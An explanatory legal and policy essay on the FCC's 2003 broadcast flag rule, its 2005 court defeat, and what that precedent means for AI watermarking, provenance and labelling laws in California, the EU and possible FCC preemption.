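# The FCC broadcast flag ruling as a precedent for AI watermarking mandates

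## What the broadcast flag rule required of television devices

The broadcast flag is a short code in a digital television signal that marks a programme for limited redistribution. In November 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting, ordered manufacturers to build television sets, computers with tuners and similar equipment to check for the code and limit redistribution accordingly, starting on 1 July 2005. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in May 2005, in *American Library Association v. FCC*, because Congress had given the agency no power over what a receiver does after a broadcast ends.

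The case is relevant to AI policy because lawmakers who want people to be able to recognise AI-generated content face a similar problem. They can require AI companies to put a machine-readable mark in an image or recording, but the mark has no effect until a product checks for it. The FCC tried to solve that problem for television by regulating the products that would do the checking. Its attempt can serve as a legal precedent on what an agency may order without new authority from Congress and as a practical example of what such an order involves, and both uses depend on what the rule required.

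### The studios' fear and the industry's proposal

American television was then moving from analog to digital transmission. Congress had set the end of 2006 as the target for stations to give up their analog channels, which would free spectrum for other uses. The timetable depended on viewers buying digital sets, which they had little reason to do without attractive programmes. This gave the film and television studios some leverage. The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Copy Protection* (2002), which opened the proceeding, noted that content companies had said they would not allow high-quality programmes on digital broadcast television without copy protection.

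They worried about the internet. Studios earn their money by selling the same work repeatedly, in cinemas, on aircraft, through rental and home sale, on cable, and finally on free television. Digital copies do not degrade, so a copy online could hurt the later sales, as file-sharing services such as Napster seemed to have done for music. But video files were still very large. *Implications of the Broadcast Flag* (2003), a primer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, put a typical song at 4 megabytes and an hour of high-definition television at 8.5 gigabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. Downloading that hour over home broadband would have taken around 14 hours.

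The flag came out of an industry committee, the Broadcast Protection Discussion Subgroup, which met from November 2001 to June 2002. More than 70 representatives of the electronics, computer, film, cable and broadcast industries took part, by the FCC's 2002 count (the agency later said more than 80). They agreed on the code itself, but not on what devices should have to do in response to it, who would enforce those duties, or who would decide which protection technologies were good enough. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), which represents the big studios, then drafted rules with five electronics companies. The FCC adopted some of that draft, changed some and rejected the rest.

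### From the transmitter to the permitted outputs

The FCC's final order, *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), let broadcasters choose whether to use the flag. The agency saw no need to compel them, since it believed they and the studios already had strong incentives to use it. A station that wanted protection switched on a small field, the Redistribution Control Descriptor, in the tables of programme information sent with the picture and sound. The field was either on or off, and the FCC barred stations from sending the extra bits that the technical standard reserved for further instructions.

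Stations still broadcast programmes unencrypted, so any tuner could receive them in usable form, and the protection depended entirely on the receiver. Some companies had urged the FCC to require encryption at the station, which would have been more secure, but every digital set already in use would then have needed new equipment to show a picture.

The rule applied to what the FCC called demodulator products, meaning devices, including computers as well as television sets, that can receive over-the-air digital television. The demodulator is the component that turns the radio signal into a stream of data. If the device checked for the flag and found none, the owner could do anything with the programme. If it found the flag, the programme became "marked content" and restrictions applied. Nearly the same restrictions applied to "unscreened content", which the device had not checked. Without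 that provision, a manufacturer could have escaped the rule by making devices that never checked.

A device could send marked content only to certain outputs:

- an analog output, with no restriction;
- a signal modulated again in a broadcast or cable format, with the flag still in it;
- a digital output protected by a technology that the FCC had approved;
- another product, if the first device kept sole control over access to the programme there, for instance by encryption;
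- on computers only, an unprotected digital display connection, at no more than 350,000 pixels per frame, about a sixth of a full high-definition picture.

The rule required digital recordings to use an approved method or be locked to the device that made them. It was meant to prevent indiscriminate redistribution, chiefly over the internet. It did not limit the number of copies, and the FCC changed the name of the proceeding from "Copy Protection" to "Content Protection" to make that clear.

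Separate from these compliance rules, a robustness rule governed how hard the protection had to be to break. The MPAA draft would have required designs that could resist experts, but the FCC required only that they resist an ordinary user with generally available tools. These tools included screwdrivers, soldering irons, debuggers and decompilers, but not products made specifically for circumvention. Companies selling bare demodulators, which cannot comply until they are built into a product, had to obtain written commitments from their buyers, on file with the FCC.

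### Thirteen approved technologies

A device could output marked content digitally only under some form of protection, so manufacturers needed to know which forms qualified. Under the MPAA draft, one way for a technology to qualify would have been use or approval by three major studios or broadcast groups. The FCC did not want one industry to hold that power, so it set up its own interim process. A company would certify that its technology was suitable and describe its security and licence terms. Opponents then had 20 days to object and the company had 10 days to reply, after which the FCC expected to decide contested cases within 90 days. It could consider technical factors, such as security and the ability to shut out compromised devices, as well as licence fees and the effect on viewers' use of programmes.

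In August 2004, the FCC's *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004) approved, with conditions, all thirteen technologies submitted in the initial round. DTCP, HDCP and TiVoGuard protected programmes in transit between devices. CPRM, Vidi, D-VHS and four versions of Sony's MagicGate covered recording. Microsoft's Windows Media DRM, RealNetworks' Helix and Thomson's SmartRight were broader digital rights management systems, which encrypt content and attach conditions of use to it.

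TiVoGuard caused a dispute because it let a customer share recordings among devices registered to one account, normally up to ten, wherever those devices were. The MPAA did not support it, and Commissioner Kevin Martin would have approved it only with controls on physical distance. Martin also worried about DTCP, the only publicly offered output technology among those approved that allowed copying. Companies building products for this market would probably need a DTCP licence, which required them to give up patent claims against others using the technology.

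The FCC also limited its approval of each technology to particular connections or recording media. Companies had to apply again to extend a technology to a new connection or medium, or to make most changes to its encryption method. Microsoft would also have to apply again if it carried out its plan to merge its system with another of its products. These requirements gave the FCC a continuing role in reviewing commercial security software, at least the part that handled broadcast television.

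### One programme, two computers

Suppose the rule had survived, and a station broadcast a flagged drama in high definition late in 2005. A viewer receives it on a computer with a compliant tuner card and Windows Media DRM. The card demodulates the signal, detects the flag in the programme tables and sends the drama to the viewing software in protected form, because the rule forbade sending compressed video without encryption over a connection that users could readily tap. The software encrypts the recording and ties it to that computer.

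Under the terms Microsoft described to the FCC, the computer could still stream the drama to ten compatible devices at once, or send it to any number of compatible storage devices attached by USB cable. Over a home network, the data could pass through no more than three routers and had to make the round trip within seven milliseconds, which kept the receiving device fairly close. A friend in another city who received the file by email could not open it because it would be encrypted.

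A neighbour records the same drama with a tuner card bought in 2003. The broadcast carries the flag in the same tables, but neither the card nor its software checks for it, so the neighbour gets an ordinary video file to copy, edit or upload. The FCC exempted equipment that predated the rule, and it counted the continued usefulness of old sets as one of the flag's advantages over encryption. However, a DVD recorded on a compliant machine would not play on existing DVD players.

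### Why the FCC acted early, and who objected

The FCC admitted that the threat of mass redistribution was "not imminent", but argued that it was coming and that delay would make it harder to address. Each older receiver sold would ignore the flag for as long as it worked. Studios were still willing to supply programmes while there were few of these receivers, but the agency thought that past some number the studios would stop and move their best work to pay television, causing free broadcasting to decline and the digital transition to stall.

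The FCC did not expect the flag to stop determined copiers. It adopted the studios' description of the flag as a "speed bump" and pointed out that the DVD business had survived even though hackers had broken DVD copy protection years before. It also relied on manufacturers such as Zenith and Thomson, which expected flag detection to add little cost, at least where they could use existing protection technologies.

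The prediction about studios was the weak part of this reasoning, because it rested mostly on what content owners and broadcasters said they would do, and they stood to gain from the rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology observed that Viacom had already withdrawn a well-publicised threat of this kind, and that plenty of high-quality programming was being broadcast digitally without a flag mandate. The group still thought the threat was real.

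The FCC relied on its ancillary jurisdiction, which lets it regulate without a specific grant of authority from Congress when doing so supports duties Congress has assigned to it. The FCC acknowledged that it had never used this power over makers of consumer equipment in this way. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy, who voted for the order, had earlier doubted that the agency had jurisdiction, and hoped that any court review would come before the rules took effect.

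Commissioners Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein accepted the case for basic protection but dissented in part, on two shared grounds. First, stations could flag anything, including news and works in the public domain. Copps pointed out that even a broadcast of a government meeting could be locked. The majority had argued that an exemption would involve the FCC in judging which programmes deserved protection, but Copps preferred to attempt those difficult judgements. Second, the criteria for approving protection technologies did not mention privacy, although the technologies might be able to record what people watched.

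*Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein* gave the example of a parent e-mailing relatives a local news clip about a child's community service award, in which Adelstein saw little threat to anyone. He also complained that the FCC had set up no way to find out whether the flag was serving its purpose of keeping valuable programmes on free television. This was a serious omission because the rule was based on a forecast.

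### Flag, provenance metadata and watermark

Rules on AI-generated content mostly concern two other kinds of mark, provenance metadata and watermarks. Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that describes how, when and with what tool someone made it, often with a cryptographic signature. A watermark is a machine-readable signal embedded in the content itself, for example to show that an AI system produced it.

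| | Where it sits | Whether it survives copying |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast flag | In the data tables sent with a programme, outside picture and sound | Stays in an exact copy of the broadcast stream; disappears on conversion to analog |
| Provenance metadata | In a record attached to the file | Stays in an exact copy of the file; a screenshot leaves it behind, and so does software that discards it on saving |
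| Watermark | In the pixels, the sound or the choice of words | Stays in exact copies and can survive compression or a change of format; heavy editing or a deliberate attack may remove it |

The flag is closer to provenance metadata than to a watermark, because the flag and the metadata both accompany the content and can be separated from it. A signature on provenance metadata exposes tampering with the record but does not prevent anyone from deleting it. Two watermarking companies, Digimarc and Macrovision, had urged the FCC to use watermarks instead because these could survive conversion to analog and back. The FCC judged the technology too immature in 2003 and encouraged further work on it.

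A broadcast flag, a signed provenance record and a watermark have no effect by themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology noted of the flag that a technical standard cannot oblige a machine to respond, which is why most of the controversy was over the device rules rather than the flag itself. A photograph with a signed provenance record looks like any other in an app that never opens the record, and a watermarked recording sounds like any other until somebody runs the right detector. Watermarks can be harder to detect than the flag, which followed a published standard that any manufacturer could build for. Reading an AI watermark may require software or a secret key that only the company behind it holds.

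## What the court decided and what it means for FCC rules on AI

Nine organisations asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to strike down the flag rule. Five were library associations: the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries, the American Association of Law Libraries, the Medical Library Association and the Special Libraries Association. The others were the Consumer Federation of America, Consumers Union and two digital rights groups, Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). They argued that Congress had never given the FCC authority to make the rule, that it conflicted with copyright law, and that the FCC's reasoning was so poor that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard ground for striking down agency action. Judge Harry Edwards, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel in *American Library Association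 v. FCC* (2005), accepted the argument about authority and did not rule on the other two.

### The librarian's affidavit

Federal courts hear a challenge to a rule only if the rule harms the challenger or probably will, a requirement called standing. An association can rely on harm to one of its members. The MPAA, which had joined the case to defend the rule, disputed the petitioners' standing, though the FCC did not. After oral argument in February 2005, the judges asked for more evidence, and the petitioners submitted 13 affidavits.

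The affidavit that established standing came from Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University, whose libraries belonged to the Association of Research Libraries. The libraries were helping a professor put short clips from a programme on Univision, the Spanish-language network, on a password-protected site for students taking a Spanish course remotely. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, but the libraries would probably have had to stop under the flag rule.

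The MPAA replied that device makers, not the FCC, would be responsible for any harm, because the makers might still win approval for products that allowed such sharing. Edwards called this argument "specious". The rule would probably prevent the libraries from sharing clips they could otherwise share. Anyone challenging an FCC rule on AI labels would need a similar witness whose specific lawful activity was threatened by the rule.

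### Why the rule failed

The FCC had relied solely on its ancillary jurisdiction, which courts allow only under two conditions. First, the rule must concern something within the agency's general jurisdiction under Title I of the Communications Act of 1934, which covers interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio. Second, the rule must be reasonably ancillary to a responsibility that Congress has given the FCC, such as regulating broadcasting.

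The FCC thought that television sets easily met the first condition, because the Act defines communication to include "apparatus" incidental to transmission, and a set is apparatus for receiving transmissions. The court read the definition more narrowly. In its view, a set is incidental to a transmission only while receiving one, and the flag did not change the broadcast and took effect only after it was complete. The court therefore limited the FCC's general power over receiving equipment, "at most", to the time when the equipment is engaged in communication.

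Edwards also worried that the FCC's reading had no limit. He drew on a 1972 case about the Sears Tower in Chicago, which a citizens' group said would cause ghost images on television screens across the area. The group wanted the FCC to intervene, if necessary by halting construction. The FCC said it had no jurisdiction over the building, and another appeals court agreed, refusing to extend the agency's power to everything that affects communications.

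Because the rule failed the first condition, the court did not need to decide whether the rule supported a duty Congress had assigned. Edwards remarked that the rules appeared to be "ancillary to nothing", but the holding does not depend on that remark.

Two later statutes confirmed the court's view. In the All Channel Receiver Act of 1962, Congress let the FCC require television sets "capable of adequately receiving" every television frequency. An earlier version of the bill would have let the agency set minimum performance standards for all sets, but Congress dropped that provision after critics objected to giving the FCC so much control over design. In 1980, the D.C. Circuit stopped the FCC from making manufacturers improve reception beyond what existing technology could achieve.

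The Communications Amendments Act of 1982 allowed the FCC to require home electronics to withstand radio interference. The congressional report on the bill described this authority as "now necessary", which suggested that the agency did not already have it. The FCC answered that the Act's purpose was to keep state and local governments from regulating in this area, but the report gave that only as a further aim. Congress would have had little reason to negotiate over such limited powers if the FCC already had general power over receivers. This inference applies to AI more easily than the argument about timing does, because it does not depend on whether a device is receiving anything.

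### What the court left open, and the later cases

The court did not decide whether the flag interfered with uses that copyright law permits, or whether the FCC's forecast about the studios was good enough to justify the rule. It also did not hold that device mandates, meaning legal rules about what hardware or its built-in software must do, are unlawful in themselves. This precedent would not block the same rule if Congress enacted it or clearly authorised the FCC to adopt it.

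The studios then went to Congress. In 2006 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a large telecommunications bill that would have restored the flag, but the full Senate never voted on it. The FCC deleted the defunct rule in 2011, along with the Fairness Doctrine and dozens of other obsolete media regulations.

Meanwhile, the D.C. Circuit was enforcing the other condition, the link to an assigned duty, more strictly. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the FCC had tried to stop the cable company Comcast from interfering with its customers' file-sharing traffic. Comcast conceded that its internet service was communication by wire, but it won because the FCC relied largely on the Act's general statements of policy, which the court held do not create duties. In *EchoStar v. FCC* (2013), the FCC had limited the copy restrictions that satellite companies could place on programmes. It defended those limits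 partly under a statute meant to let people buy set-top boxes from independent sellers. The court found the connection too weak, so even a statute about devices does not support every rule about how those devices handle programmes.

The FCC also asked the court in 2005 to defer to its reading of the Act, as courts then usually did when a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable. Edwards refused, reasoning that an agency earns deference only where Congress has delegated authority to it. The Supreme Court undermined that reasoning in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), which extended deference to agencies' views of their own jurisdiction, and then ended this kind of deference altogether in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). To defend an AI rule today, the FCC would have to persuade judges that its reading of the Act is the best one.

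### Where the FCC's AI proceedings stand

In July 2024 the FCC voted 3–2, along party lines, to propose a rule on AI in political advertisements. According to the law firm Pillsbury, radio and television stations would have to ask political advertisers whether an advertisement contained AI-generated content and, if it did, say so on air immediately before or during the advertisement and in their public files.

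*American Library* poses little obstacle to this proposal, since a station broadcasting an announcement is plainly engaged in communication. The dispute is about whether Congress gave the FCC any power over the content, and FIRE, a free-speech group, argued that it did not. Communications Daily (2024) reported that Brendan Carr, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against the proposal and cited *Loper Bright* for the view that Congress should decide. The closest precedent is probably *Motion Picture Association of America v. FCC* (2002), in which the D.C. Circuit struck down a requirement for spoken descriptions of television pictures because the FCC's general authority did not extend to programme content.

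The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal or formally withdrawn it since Carr became chairman in January 2025. The proposal is not in the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, but that list covers only rules likely to significantly affect many small businesses and other small entities.

Under Carr the FCC has turned to preemption, in which federal law, or a federal agency acting within its powers, overrides state law. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked the agency to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with its work. That September the FCC included the question in a broader inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the agency asked whether state or local AI laws might prohibit the provision of wireline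 telecommunications services, and took comments until mid-December.

Trade groups supported the inquiry, but a coalition of state attorneys general told the FCC to leave the decision to Congress. In their filing, which the California Attorney General published, they warned that the claimed power could even bar a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of citations invented by AI.

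In the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, President Trump directed the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on a possible national standard for AI model reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws. The chairman must do so within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes a list of state AI laws it considers onerous. Commerce was due to publish the list by 11 March 2026 but had not done so by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

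The day after the signing, Carr said the FCC would open the proceeding, but it does not seem to have done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reviewed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws up to 29 November and listed no FCC action under the order or from the 2025 inquiry.

### Whether the FCC could override state AI laws

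The executive order cannot supply authority that the Communications Act does not, as the law firm ZwillGen pointed out. Harold Feld, a senior vice president at Public Knowledge, one of the nine petitioners in 2005, argues that the Act supplies none. His argument in Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* has four premises:

1. An agency can preempt state law only on a subject that it has authority to regulate.
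2. The FCC's relevant powers are over telecommunications services, such as telephone service, and AI is not one. Neither is broadband, since a federal appeals court has classed it as an information service, over which the FCC has far less power.
3. AI does not even count as an information service, because the Act defines those as services offered "via telecommunications", and AI reaches its users over broadband.
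4. Ancillary jurisdiction cannot fill the gap, because *American Library* excludes matters that occur before or after the actual transmission.

If all this is right, the FCC can neither regulate AI nor stop states from doing so.

Case law strongly supports the link between the FCC's power to regulate and its power to preempt state law. Lawrence Spiwak traces this link through a series of broadband disputes in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit let the FCC give up most of its authority over broadband but struck down its attempt to stop states from adopting their own rules. Two other appeals courts later used similar reasoning to uphold California's net neutrality law and New York's cap on broadband prices for poor households.

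Judge Stephen Williams, dissenting in *Mozilla*, thought it odd that an agency could preempt states when it regulated heavily but not when it chose to regulate lightly. That is a reasonable objection, but Williams also stressed that the FCC could still reclassify broadband and regulate it again. Feld finds no comparable power over AI that the agency could use later.

Feld's claim that AI is not an information service is weaker. The Act distinguishes telecommunications, which is the transmission of information, from a telecommunications service, which is the sale of that transmission to the public. Broadband can be an information service and still involve telecommunications, so an AI product reached over broadband may be offered "via telecommunications". Feld's conclusion does not depend on this claim, because he argues that the FCC would lack authority even if AI were an information service.

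Feld's account of *American Library* goes further than the opinion. Edwards wrote about devices after a transmission, or when not engaged in one, but did not discuss the time before one. The principle does favour Feld's reading, because if the FCC can regulate equipment only while it is communicating, it seems unable to regulate that equipment beforehand either. The Sears Tower case also supports him, since it did not concern events after a broadcast. Still, a court that adopted Feld's reading would be extending the precedent.

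Much AI regulation concerns what happens before transmission. A company trains and tests a model, and can watermark an image, before anyone sends the image. Chatbots are less clear-cut because they send text while generating it, so the FCC could argue that the company is communicating as the model runs. The FCC would still have to identify a statutory duty that its rule supported.

Carr has pointed to a different source of power, Section 253 of the Communications Act. Because Congress wrote preemption into that section, the FCC would not need ancillary jurisdiction to use it. Carr said it lets the agency step in when a state or local law prohibits the deployment of "modern infrastructure". But Feld notes that the section covers laws that prevent someone from providing a "telecommunications service". A state law that barred telephone companies from using AI to route calls might qualify, though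 a law requiring an image generator to watermark its pictures probably would not.

Spiwak also thinks the FCC is highly unlikely to succeed under Section 253, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the section is about barriers to telecommunications. His view carries some weight because he wants the federal government to override state AI laws. He fears that stretching the Act to override them could greatly expand the FCC's powers, and he would rather Congress passed a law.

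Congress may preempt some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast describes a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

### Three invented device rules

Suppose the FCC, without a new statute, required televisions to detect an AI watermark in an incoming programme and display a label. The rule has a fair chance of counting as regulation of communication, because the set would do this while receiving a broadcast. But the flag rule also restricted what a set could send to other devices during a live programme, and the court still treated its effects as coming after the transmission. Edwards did not explain when a transmission is complete. If each moment of video is complete once the set has received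 it, the label would also come after the transmission, too late for the FCC to regulate it.

Even if the FCC won that argument, it would still have to show that the labels help it carry out one of its legal duties. The 1962 Act concerns the reception of channels, and the 2002 decision on spoken descriptions makes a general duty to regulate broadcasting a poor basis for rules about content. When Congress wanted televisions to read programme ratings and let parents block programmes, it passed a statute in 1996 requiring the V-chip. Without a similar statute for AI labels, the FCC would probably lose.

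A rule that made televisions scan saved recordings for AI watermarks would fail at an earlier step. The television would be examining a stored file after the broadcast had ended, so *American Library* would apply directly. The television might be receiving another programme at that moment, but that would not help the FCC, because the requirement to scan would not depend on it. A court could reject the rule without asking which of the FCC's duties it supported.

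If the FCC required phones to check internet video for watermarks as it streams, *American Library* would probably not defeat the rule, except for videos already saved on the phone, because a phone is engaged in communication by wire or radio while it streams. But the FCC would also have to tie the rule to a duty Congress has given it. Congress has given it a few responsibilities for internet video, such as captions on some programmes, but none for telling viewers whether AI made a video. The agency would have to rely on broad statements of policy about the internet, as it did in *Comcast*, and would very likely lose for the same reason.

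## Who must mark and who must detect under today's AI content laws

The FCC does not require AI companies to mark the content their systems produce, but California and the European Union have both passed laws that do. Such a law can impose up to four duties: to mark content, to detect marks in content received from others, to show the result to a user, and to restrict what the user can do with the content. The broadcast flag rule required television equipment to detect the flag and restrict what viewers could do with programmes that carried it. Broadcasters could choose whether to flag a programme, and manufacturers did not have to tell viewers when a programme was flagged.

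Both AI laws require AI companies to mark their output, whereas the broadcast flag rule regulated the devices that received the signal. California will add detection and display requirements in January 2027, but neither law restricts what people do with marked content.

### What California requires of AI companies

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942 and has amended it three times. In 2025, AB 853 extended it to online platforms, sites that offer AI models for download, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. On 30 September 2026, the governor signed SB 1000, which rewrote the duties of AI providers, and AB 2713, which rewrote those of platforms.

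Providers have had to mark their output since 2 August 2026. At first this applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes, removed the threshold. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Where technically feasible, the provider must put a "latent disclosure", meaning a mark that people do not normally notice, in images, video and audio that the system creates or alters. The mark must give:

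- the provider's name;
- the system's name and version;
- the time and date;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created or altered the content.

The marking duty does not cover text or minor changes such as cropping and colour correction. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people are exempt until 2029.

SB 1000 leaves open whether the mark should be a watermark or provenance metadata. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which favours a watermark, but also work with widely recognised industry standards, which favours metadata. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, expects many companies to use C2PA, an open standard for signed provenance metadata that neither California nor the EU requires by name. Katz works for a company that develops provenance technology, but the forecast is plausible because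 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have indicated that they will adopt the standard.

Providers must also offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file. The tool runs only when somebody submits a file or a link, so this duty differs from the detection duty in the flag rule. A provider can instead direct users to another company's tool, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

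The original Act, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, also required providers to offer users a visible label. SB 1000 dropped this requirement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both bills, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic.

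A licensee could modify a system so that it stops marking its output. A provider that knows of this has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the provider must report it to the state's Attorney General. But providers do not have to monitor their licensees. From January 2027, sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer one that fails to mark its output. The FCC faced a similar problem with bare demodulators, so it made their sellers obtain written commitments from buyers.

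### California's platforms and cameras

The platform duties begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. Under AB 2713 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, 2026), a platform must check whether the content it distributes has provenance data. It must then show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera, and let them inspect the details.

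The platform must also avoid knowingly stripping the data, as far as is technically feasible. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, lists a ban on "the deletion of a digital watermark" among the new protections, probably referring to this provision. If so, the description is too broad, because the provision applies only to large platforms and does not stop a user from deleting a mark. The flag rule similarly required a device that sent a marked programme onward as an ordinary broadcast signal to leave the flag in it.

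Under AB 2713, a platform must read a mark only if it follows, or is interoperable with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. The platform does not have to remove or block anything. The original Act did not clearly require AI providers to use such marks, so a provider could have complied with a mark that no platform had to read. SB 1000 closes most of this gap by requiring interoperable marks. The flag rule avoided the problem because every station used the same published code.

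The FCC insisted on approving protection technologies itself, partly to keep the studios from controlling the choice. California does not have to review each product, but its approach gives private standards bodies considerable power. Katz notes that under C2PA, companies such as Adobe that build the signing tools also help decide which signers to trust.

Camera makers are the last group to be covered. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies to cameras, phones and voice recorders that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028. These devices must, by default, embed in recordings a mark giving the manufacturer, the device and the time, where this is feasible and consistent with industry standards. AB 853 also set the Act's general penalty at $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance by a provider, platform or device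 maker counts as a separate violation.

This mandate applies to devices, but it requires a phone to mark what it records, not to check what it receives. It supports what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as a three-step plan: label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display both labels online.

Much of the plan had appeared in an earlier bill, AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. It would have required AI companies to add watermarks, large platforms to add labels and new cameras to include a marking option. The bill passed the Assembly in 2024 but died in the Senate without a final vote. Wicks then brought back the platform and camera provisions in AB 853.

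### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated them. The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

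The law firm Reed Smith lists translations, source code, short outputs and material that passes only between machines as exempt. Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that use AI systems, which the Act calls deployers, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Unlike the provider's mark, which is for software, this disclosure is for people to see. Breaching either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

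The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply. According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), providers following the code should make detectors available so that users and others can check whether content came from AI. They should also combine several marking techniques, such as metadata and watermarks. The code does not prescribe a single technique because none yet meets all four of the Act's criteria: effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability.

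Article 50 does not require anyone to run these detectors on content from elsewhere. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, platforms that merely host or transmit other people's AI content are generally not deployers, and people who receive it have no duties, though the guidelines encourage them to preserve marks. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. This may lead some platforms to look for AI marks, but it is much less specific than California's rule.

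| | Broadcast flag rule | California AI Transparency Act | Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who marks | Broadcasters, if they choose | AI providers; makers of new recording devices from 2028 | AI providers; deployers add visible disclosures to deepfakes and some text |
| Who must detect | Makers of demodulator products, through the device | Large platforms from 2027; providers only supply a checking tool | Nobody; the code asks providers to supply detectors |
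| What follows from detection | Limits on digital outputs and recordings | The platform informs the user | No automatic consequence |
| Who chooses the technique | The FCC, which adopted an industry code and approved protection technologies | Providers and device makers, within industry standards | Providers, if the result meets the Act's criteria |
| Legal source | Agency order without specific authority from Congress | State statute | EU regulation |

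### The closest duty to the flag rule

California's platform duty comes closest to the broadcast flag, because it is the only duty in the two AI laws that makes a company look for marks in other people's content. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, similarly require platforms to check file metadata for AI marks and label the content that carries them. Katz notes that China has not extended comparable requirements to hardware manufacturers.

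If someone makes a picture of a flooded bridge with an image generator in February 2027 and posts it on a large social network, the generator must mark the picture, and the network must look for the mark, show users the information in it and try to keep it intact. If a user saves the picture to a phone and emails it to a relative, neither person's phone has to look for the mark, and both people can open, copy and edit the picture as if it had none. The flag rule would have imposed its restrictions at this stage, on the viewer's own equipment.

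The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier draft of AB 853 that counted web browsers with more than 2 million users as large platforms. Because browsers run on personal devices, this could have brought detection onto people's own computers and phones, though only within the browser. The final law left browsers out.

No law or prominent pending bill appears to require personal devices to detect an AI mark and block the content. American states consider more than a thousand AI bills a year, so an obscure proposal may exist. Laws that require removal usually depend on what an image shows. For example, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove non-consensual intimate images after a valid request from the person depicted, whether or not the images have an AI mark.

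### Why the 2005 ruling does not reach these laws

*American Library* limits what the FCC may do without authority from Congress, not what Congress may enact. Congress had passed device mandates much like the flag years before the case. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital audio recorders to read copy-control codes and block copies of copies. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 required new analog video recorders to respond to a copy-control signal.

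State legislatures can pass laws without a grant of power from Congress, unless the Constitution or federal law stops them. The EU adopted the AI Act under its own treaties, and American courts have no power to review it. The reasoning in *American Library* could still matter if an official body exceeded its authority under one of these statutes. The European Commission acknowledges a similar limit when it says its code cannot add obligations to the AI Act.

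### Constitutional limits on American labelling laws

The First Amendment is probably the most serious limit, because it bars some laws that compel people and companies to speak. The Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision made courts more lenient toward laws that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products. A hidden record of which system made an image and when seems to fit this description. But if the image is a user's art or political satire, a court might see the mark as an addition to the user's speech rather than a fact about the company's product.

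The clearest decision on AI labels is *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, which Elon Musk shared in July 2024. California then passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI content about elections but allowed parody if it carried a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez of the federal trial court in Sacramento blocked most of the law, partly because the label would have filled Kohls's screen and obscured his message. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025.

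*Kohls* suggests that requiring large visible labels on political speech is legally risky, but it is less relevant to hidden marks, which don't change how the picture looks. California therefore made its Act easier to defend by dropping the visible label. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, and no court seems to have ruled on the AI Transparency Act itself.

Platforms could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Act, which largely protects them from liability as publishers of their users' content and overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez relied on it in 2025 to strike down AB 2655, a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. A platform could argue that the duty to display provenance data also regulates how it publishes other people's posts. California could reply that platforms still decide what to publish and must only display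 information that already accompanies the file. That reply is reasonable, but AB 2655 required labels as well as removals, so California could still lose.

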